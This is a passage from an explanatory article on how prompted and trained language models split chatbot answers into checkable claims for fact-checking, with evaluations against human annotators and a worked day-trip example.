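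A common compromise is to send a short piece of text together with the surrounding text. Liu and colleagues split long documents into chunks, preferably at paragraph breaks, and give the model the previous chunk as context for each one. The prompt must then specify which part to extract from. *CIG* (2026), which extracts claims from group discussions, tells the model to use the context only to resolve references. Without that rule, the model could extract the same claim twice, once when its passage is the target and again when that passage is context.

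Sometimes other parts of the system determine how an answer is split into claims. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) check answers that cite moments in a video or audio recording. The citations belong to sentences, so the researchers split the answer one sentence at a time and attach each sentence's citations to every claim from it.

The extractor may also need the user's question. Choi and colleagues give the example "who plays Harley on Stuck in the Middle?", answered with just "Jenna Ortega". The answer alone contains nothing to check, but an extractor that also sees the question can write "Jenna Ortega plays Harley on Stuck in the Middle". FacTool includes the problem in its arithmetic prompt but not the question in its question-answering prompt. Omitting the question matters less for FacTool because it is designed for long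 answers.

However, the question itself can contain an error. Suppose a user asks which Nobel Prize Marie Curie won in 1905, and the chatbot replies, "The Nobel Prize in Physics." The extractor will probably write that she won the physics prize in 1905, which is false because she won it in 1903. It seems fair to count this as the chatbot's error because it accepted the user's date, but a definition should state whether details from the question count as part of the response.

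### One prompt or several

FacTool and VeriScore extract and rewrite claims in a single step, while SAFE and Claimify use several. A single step costs less, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes for VeriScore. Separate steps make it easier to see where an error occurred, but a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones.

The later steps can use ordinary software instead of a language model. *CREDENCE* prompts a model to split a sentence and then checks the result with rules. In one example, the model divides a sentence about Albert Einstein into two claims, the second of which begins with "He". The software flags the missing name and inserts "Albert Einstein". If the rules can't fix a problem, the model gets only one more attempt, because repairing a compound claim can create another.

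### Unreadable, empty and invented output

Extraction prompts usually require a strict format so that software can read the list. One such format is JSON, a standard notation for lists and labelled fields. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 versions that Chern and colleagues used in 2023 often returned invalid JSON, and the researchers had to rerun those samples. Rehman and Yeh (2026) still allow up to three attempts in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

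The format can also affect the quality of the answers. Wan and colleagues tested three formats for a related task, deciding whether a sentence contains anything that the video or audio could confirm. JSON with a field for reasoning before the verdict worked best for all three Gemini models they tested. Compared with a prompt that asked only for a verdict, it raised Gemini-3-Pro's balanced accuracy from 79.0% to 84.2%, but Gemini-3-Flash's by only 0.3 points.

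An empty list can mean that the response contains no claims or that extraction failed. Wu and colleagues give a score of zero in both cases, so a refusal counts as a completely inaccurate answer, whereas FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. Choi and colleagues tell the model never to return an empty list, which could force it to produce a claim from an answer such as "I don't know". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* handles this better by letting the extractor return an empty list but requiring a reason.

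The last practical problem is that an extractor may produce claims that the response doesn't make. Most of the 2026 prompts forbid adding information, but a system can also remove such claims with an entailment test before it searches for evidence. Wanner and colleagues tested each claim against the sentence it came from. That sentence may not be enough if the extractor has replaced pronouns, since "It lies east of Java" doesn't entail "Krakatoa lies east of Java" without the context that identifies "it". Testing against the whole response is therefore safer. The test can only remove claims, so it doesn't help with content that the extractor missed.

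### A definition for a new task

Suppose a travel company wants to check day trips planned by a chatbot. A user asks for a Saturday in Aldport, an invented town, and gets this answer:

> Start at the Harbour Museum, the best in town. It opens at 9 and costs €12. Tram 4 then takes you to the castle in about 15 minutes, before the crowds arrive.

The company could use the following definition:

| Part | Text for the prompt | Ambiguity it removes |
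|---|---|---|
| Unit | A claim states one opening time, one price or one journey for one place or route. If a sentence lists several, write one claim for each. | Whether "the museum and the castle open at 9" is one claim or two |
| Inclusions | Include approximate figures, and keep words such as "about". | Whether "about 15 minutes" is precise enough to check |
| Exclusions | Leave out opinions, advice, and predictions about crowds or weather. | Whether "start at the museum" is a claim |
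| Context rule | Name the place and the town. Take the day of the visit from the user's question, but nothing else. | Which day's opening hours to look up |
| Overlap rule | Don't write a claim that only repeats part of another claim. | Whether "tram 4 goes to the castle" counts separately from the travel time |
| Output format | Return a JSON list. Each entry has a "claim" and a "span", the exact words it came from. If there are no claims, return an empty list and a reason. | Whether an empty list means that extraction failed |

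Applied by hand, it gives three claims, shown here without their spans:

1. The Harbour Museum in Aldport opens at 9 on Saturdays.
2. Admission to the Harbour Museum in Aldport costs €12.
3. Tram 4 takes about 15 minutes from the Harbour Museum to the castle in Aldport.

The second claim is still ambiguous if adults and children pay different prices. The company could add a rule that a price without further details means the adult price.

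## Can a prompted model replace human annotators?

Chern and colleagues aim to use a prompt to replace both people who write claims by hand and extractors trained on those claims. They test this by comparing ChatGPT's claims with human-written ones. Later studies have mostly used an easier test, which checks whether the response makes the claims that a model extracts from it.

### What it costs to write claims by hand

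RoSE gives a rough estimate of how long people take to extract claims. Liu and colleagues needed over 150 hours of in-house annotation to build it, and it contains about 21,800 atomic content units from 2,500 reference summaries. If writing the units took all of that time, each unit took about 25 seconds and each summary about 3.6 minutes. The annotators were researchers who had trained themselves on the task, so other people might be slower or split the text differently.

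Writing claims by hand is reasonable for summaries that researchers annotate once and reuse for every new system, but much less practical when each new response needs its own list. Wanner and colleagues worked with roughly 6,000 biographies, in which FActScore's prompt finds an average of 32.6 claims each. At 25 seconds per claim, people would need more than 1,300 hours to write one list for each biography. Producing the lists for all the methods they compared took 120 hours on a graphics processor.

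Extracting claims is only part of the work of checking facts by hand. In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), annotators split ChatGPT's answers into claims, judged evidence for each claim and corrected the errors. Without software support, this took about an hour and a half for a 120-word answer and more than four hours for a 400-word one. With a tool that suggested claims and evidence, answers of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. Wang and colleagues found that collecting and judging evidence was the slowest step, so automating extraction alone would save less time than these figures suggest. They put the cost of a fully automatic check at $30 to $50 or more per 100 responses, at 2023 prices.

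### FacTool's test on RoSE

Chern and colleagues took 100 reference summaries from RoSE, with 527 claims in all, and treated each summary as if a chatbot had written it. They used GPT-4, ChatGPT and Flan-T5 XXL (an open model from Google) to extract claims, then compared the results with RoSE's human-written units.

For each extracted claim, they found the most similar human claim from the same summary. They averaged these similarities within each summary, and then over all the summaries. If a summary has extracted claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and human claims $g_1, \dots, g_m$, the score over $N$ summaries is:

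$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{summaries}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, \text{Sim}(c_i, g_j)$$

The table gives F1 scores for four measures of similarity between claims. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two claims share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context, so a synonym can count as a match.

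| Extractor | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.786 | 0.677 | 0.767 | 0.718 |
| ChatGPT | 0.784 | 0.661 | 0.766 | 0.717 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.733 | 0.641 | 0.724 | 0.541 |

Chern and colleagues conclude that the models' claims closely match those of human annotators. They chose ChatGPT for FacTool because it was cheaper than GPT-4 and about as good. Flan-T5 XXL could read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, too few for their longer responses.

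The test has no baseline for judging ChatGPT's BERTScore of 0.717, which doesn't mean that 71.7% of its claims were right. A second person could provide a baseline by splitting the same summaries into claims without seeing the first person's list. If the two people's lists also scored about 0.72 against each other, ChatGPT would be as good as a human annotator by this measure, but if they scored 0.95, it would be clearly worse.

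The formula also ignores missing claims, because it averages only over the claims that the model extracted. RoSE has seven claims for the summary about Tomas Berdych. An extractor that returned only one of them, "Tomas Berdych defeated Gael Monfis 6-1, 6-4", would get a perfect score despite missing the other six.

High word overlap can also hide a change of meaning. The false claim "Gael Monfis defeated Tomas Berdych 6-1, 6-4" contains the same words as the true one, so its ROUGE-1 score is 1. Its ROUGE-2 score is 0.63 if each number counts as a word, slightly below ChatGPT's average of 0.66. ChatGPT probably made few errors like this, but the scores can't rule them out.

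The models' claims seem to have been longer than the human ones, judging by the precision and recall behind the ROUGE-1 scores. If the human claims served as the reference, as is usual, GPT-4's claims contained on average 88% of the words in the closest human claim, while 26% of the words in GPT-4's claims were not in that human claim. The figures were 89% and 35% for Flan-T5 XXL, and 83% and 22% for ChatGPT. The extra words could be a second fact, which would make the claim less atomic, or a name in place of a pronoun, which FacTool's prompt requires.

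The test was easier than FacTool's actual task in some ways. People had written the summaries, and a news summary contains less advice and opinion than a typical chatbot answer. The summaries were also short, with about five claims each, whereas a FActScore biography has about 35. Both worked examples in the prompt came from RoSE, so they showed ChatGPT how RoSE's writers split a text. This is a legitimate use of examples, but it makes the result less informative about new kinds of text that have no examples yet.

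Chern and colleagues ran no such test for arithmetic or citations, so their results don't show how many calculations or papers ChatGPT overlooked.

### What people found when they read the claims

Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human annotators more directly. They gave ChatGPT the whole answer as context, along with three worked examples, and had it split one sentence at a time into claims. Ten annotators, ranging from master's students to professors, then produced their own lists in pairs. The two members of each pair worked separately before settling their differences.

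The final data covers 94 answers, in which 277 sentences contained something worth checking. ChatGPT and the annotators had the same number of claims for 211 of these sentences, or 76%. ChatGPT had more claims for 48 and fewer for 18. In the 211 sentences with equal counts, the wording of the claims was also close, with a word overlap of 0.88.

These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the annotators' tool showed them automatically extracted claims, which they could edit. An annotator who would have split a sentence into three claims may well accept a reasonable list of two. Wang and colleagues warn that the automatic steps in their tool may bias the annotations.

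ChatGPT was much worse at deciding which sentences to check than at splitting them. In a separate test without worked examples, it had to say whether each of the 311 sentences in the data contained a factual statement. It wrongly rejected 46 of the 277 sentences that did, about a sixth, and, judging by the reported rates, accepted about 12 of the 34 that didn't. Its accuracy was 81.4%. Accepting every sentence would have scored 89.1%, though it would have filtered nothing out.

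Newer models make few errors that a reader can spot. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract claims from biographies and from answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers reviewed 410 claims from 15 answers and found that the answers did make 409 of them. Thirteen of the 410 needed surrounding text to make sense, and the reviewers noticed only three missing claims.

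*VetScore* used Gemini 3 Flash to extract claims, and reviewers found problems, mostly minor, in 11 of the 120 segments they checked. In five segments, the claims slightly changed the meaning of the text. Three segments needed further splitting, two had an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one produced an uninformative claim. The reviewers found no invented claims and no omissions.

Both results are encouraging, although the researchers were reviewing their own systems. They also read the model's list without first writing their own, which makes omissions easy to overlook, because a reviewer can see a wrong claim in the list but has to go back through the response to notice a missing one.

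The results may not carry over to other subjects or prompts either. *VetScore* reports that Huang et al. (2025) found that FActScore's method produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims from medical text, while VeriScore and Core often left claims out. The differences could come from the models as much as from the prompts, but a low error rate on biographies does not justify skipping the check in medicine.

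### Faithful claims of different sizes

Checking that a response makes each claim doesn't show whether the extractor split the text in the right places. Wang and colleagues discuss the sentence "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king." An extractor could treat this as one claim or split it into two, one about the monarchy and one about the king. A reviewer like those in Bouchard and colleagues' study should accept either list, because both are faithful and neither leaves out a fact. But Canada does have a king, so the sentence's factual precision is 0% with one claim and 50% with two.

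Wang and colleagues call an atomic claim "subjective and ambiguous". They compared a model's claims with lists written by people, which does test where to split the text, as does FacTool's test, but both used models from 2023. The two reviews from 2026 used much better models but mostly tested faithfulness. *VetScore* comes closest to testing the splitting, because its reviewers found three segments that needed to be split further, but they had only their own judgment of how finely to split.

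A faithful claim can also be the wrong size for the checker. Bouchard and colleagues tested a way of finding errors without outside evidence. It turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of possible error. This worked poorly with atomic claims. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" comes from a sentence that also calls her a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has five correct answers, so a model that knows all of them can look inconsistent. The full sentence leads to a better question, because only the list of all five professions answers it completely.

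The method did better with whole sentences than with atomic claims in most cases, even though errors are generally harder to detect in sentences. Nearly all the claims Gemini extracted were faithful, so more faithful extraction wouldn't have helped, and someone had to choose a different unit instead.

### Does the written definition do the work?

If a researcher only has to supply a written definition, as Chern and colleagues suggest, changing the definition should change the claims. Wanner and colleagues' comparison suggests that the worked examples may matter more. Three of their prompts are similar enough to show the effect of each part:

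| Prompt | Instruction, paraphrased | Worked examples | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Break the sentence into independent facts | Sentences split by Min and colleagues | 32.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Say what the sentence claims, splitting it as much as possible and adding nothing | The same | 32.9 |
| Wanner and colleagues | Break the sentence into individual facts | The same sentences, split more finely by hand | 43.5 |

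Each prompt contained seven fixed examples and one that software chose for its similarity to the new sentence. The first two prompts had the same examples but different instructions, and they produced almost the same number of claims. The explicit request to split "as much as possible" seems to have had hardly any effect. For a sentence about John Nash's education, the two prompts produced identical lists of claims. The first and third prompts had nearly the same instruction but different examples, and the third prompt produced one-third more claims than the first.

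With one fixed example instead of seven, FActScore's prompt produced only 1.3 more claims per biography, and the quality of the claim lists hardly changed. The number of examples evidently matters less than what they look like.

This is decent evidence that examples influence granularity, but it doesn't show that definitions are useless. None of the three instructions defines a fact. "Independent facts" and "individual facts" mean nearly the same thing, so there was little reason to expect different results. Wanner and colleagues also used only biographies and read the claims extracted from only two sentences. A page of rules with exclusions and borderline cases might override the examples, especially with a newer model.

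Magomere and colleagues provide some evidence that written instructions can work without worked examples. Using instructions alone, they prompt the model to find the verifiable part of a sentence, rewrite it so that it makes sense without context, identify relations such as cause or attribution, and only then write the claims. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, their prompt scored a macro F1 of about 69.2 for the final verdicts. VeriScore's prompt, which includes examples, scored 69.8 with the same model, and FActScore's scored 65.5. These scores measure whether a checker reaches the right verdict, so they don't show whether the model split the text as instructed.

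Earlier results also suggest that instructions matter. Claimify did much worse without the stage that selects verifiable content. GPT-5.6 Luna usually followed a detailed definition when it extracted claims from coding agents' reasoning, but that test didn't show what the model would have extracted without the definition.

Instructions may influence which statements a model counts as claims more than where it splits them. A model can apply the rule "leave out opinions" to a new sentence, but "one fact" leaves it mostly unclear where to split the sentence. An example makes this clear by showing where one fact ends. This explanation would fit the results so far, but a proper test would vary the definition and the examples independently and compare the extracted claims with lists that people wrote under each definition.

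In FacTool's question-answering prompt, the two worked examples probably define the claim at least as much as the written definition does.

### Trained extractors

Instead of prompting a model, researchers can train one for extraction. In 2023, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T0, an open model with three billion parameters, on about 11,600 human-written units from 1,000 news summaries in RoSE. They then used ROUGE-1 to compare the model's units with human ones on other summaries. They matched each unit in either set with the closest one in the other, so missing units lowered the score. The F1 was 0.817 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.796 on XSum and 0.871 on SamSum.

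ChatGPT scored 0.784 on the same measure in FacTool's test. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the summaries may differ and FacTool's test matched in only one direction. Still, ChatGPT with two examples in its prompt seems to have come nearly as close to the human units as a smaller model trained on thousands of them. This comparison supports Chern and colleagues' argument about cost more persuasively than any of the scores in their table.

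The quality of the training data limits a trained extractor. *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2025) presents FEVERFact, a dataset of about 17,000 claims from 4,400 Wikipedia sentences. Annotators wrote the claims for FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset, but the link between each claim and its source sentence was lost. Ullrich and colleagues reconstructed the links by matching each group of claims to the sentence that entailed the most of them. In a sample of 89 sentences, they judged 94.4% of the matches correct.

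The original instructions asked for two to five claims per sentence, and the median was four. To see how much the annotators had left out, Ullrich and colleagues counted the words in names of people, places and other entities, and found that the claims contained only about 67% of those in the source sentences. Some of the missing names may not have been worth a claim, but the annotators' lists are clearly incomplete.

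An incomplete human reference list lowers a thorough extractor's score. Ullrich and colleagues score an extracted list of claims on coverage, the share of the human list's information that it contains, and on focus, the share of its own information that also appears in the human list. If a sentence contains eight facts and the annotator wrote down four, a model that extracts all eight has perfect coverage but a focus of about 50%. A model trained on these lists would learn to extract only four. That makes sense if the annotators chose the four facts most worth checking, but not if they stopped because the instructions told them to.

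Ullrich and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with three examples, with several trained models. The smallest was a T5 model trained first to write one-sentence summaries and then on 3,500 FEVERFact passages. They describe its results as competitive with the other models'. Training a small model can therefore still be practical for a narrow task with plenty of human-written claims, particularly for people who can't afford to run a large one.

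More recent extractors learn from prompted models instead of from people. Magomere and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, split sentences according to their written prompt. After the researchers had removed badly formatted output, 13,700 training examples remained.
2. The small model learned to imitate these examples.
3. The small model then practised on 2,300 passages that already had labels for whether evidence supported them. It earned a reward for correct formatting, for claims that led the checker to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist of quality criteria. Another language model applied the checklist.

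The table compares final verdicts across six test settings, using the same checker throughout and no handwritten claims. VeriScore's trained extractor uses Mistral-7B, and the others use Llama-3.1-8B.

| Extractor | What it learned from | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | Worked examples in the prompt | 65.5 |
| VeriScore's trained extractor | 13,400 lists of claims from GPT-4 | 68.9 |
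| Magomere and colleagues' prompt | Written instructions only | 69.2 |
| VeriScore's prompt | Worked examples in the prompt | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained extractor | Claims from a larger model, then rewards | 71.8 |

Training improved on the best prompt by only about two points, and VeriScore's trained extractor did slightly worse than VeriScore's prompt. Much of FActScore's deficit may come from the number of claims it extracts. Given single sentences from one set of biographies, its prompt produced 10.8 claims per sentence, while VeriScore's produced 2.5. A sentence passed only if every claim did, so extracting more claims gave the checker more chances to reject a correct sentence by mistake.

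Training and prompting are therefore less distinct than they were in 2023, because the written instructions now also shape the trained extractor, through the larger model's examples and the checklist. Training a small model makes sense for someone who has to process many responses cheaply. They still have to decide what a claim is, and may have to retrain the model if that decision changes.

### What people still do

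Someone still has to decide what counts as one claim. A model can draft a definition, but a person has to specify whether a user would consider an answer with one wrong date half right or useless.

Writing good examples takes far less time than annotating a dataset. Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand, and their prompt then produced an average of 43.5 claims for each of roughly 6,000 biographies, or about 260,000 claims in total, twelve times as many as in RoSE. An oddity in one of the 21 sentences could affect thousands of those claims, so each example deserves more care than a single entry in a large dataset.

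People also still judge the claims that models extract. In *VetScore*, three veterinary students or practitioners per claim decided whether the cited sources supported 4,986 extracted claims. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62, so they often disagreed about the verdict even when judging the same claim.

Someone has to audit a sample of the extracted claims. An entailment test can do part of this, though in Wanner and colleagues' work it removed only 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography. Reviewers should look mainly for missing claims and for splitting that doesn't suit the task, because the test can't detect either.

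A useful audit would have two people split the same responses into claims before they see the model's lists. Suppose the travel company from the previous section tries this with a response that says a museum is open from 9 to 5. The company defines a claim as a statement of one opening time. One employee writes a single claim, and the other writes two, one for opening and one for closing. Neither version would be an error if the model produced it, because the definition doesn't specify which is correct. The company should add a rule or an example before it measures how often the model splits claims incorrectly.

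A small sample can reveal common problems, but it gives only a rough error rate. *VetScore* found problems in 11 of 120 segments, which is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. Bouchard and colleagues' 410 claims came from only 15 answers, and claims from the same answer tend to share problems, so the sample is effectively smaller than 410. Reading a few claims from each of many answers would give a better estimate for the same effort. Even if reading a claim took 25 seconds, as writing one did in RoSE, 410 claims would take less than three hours.
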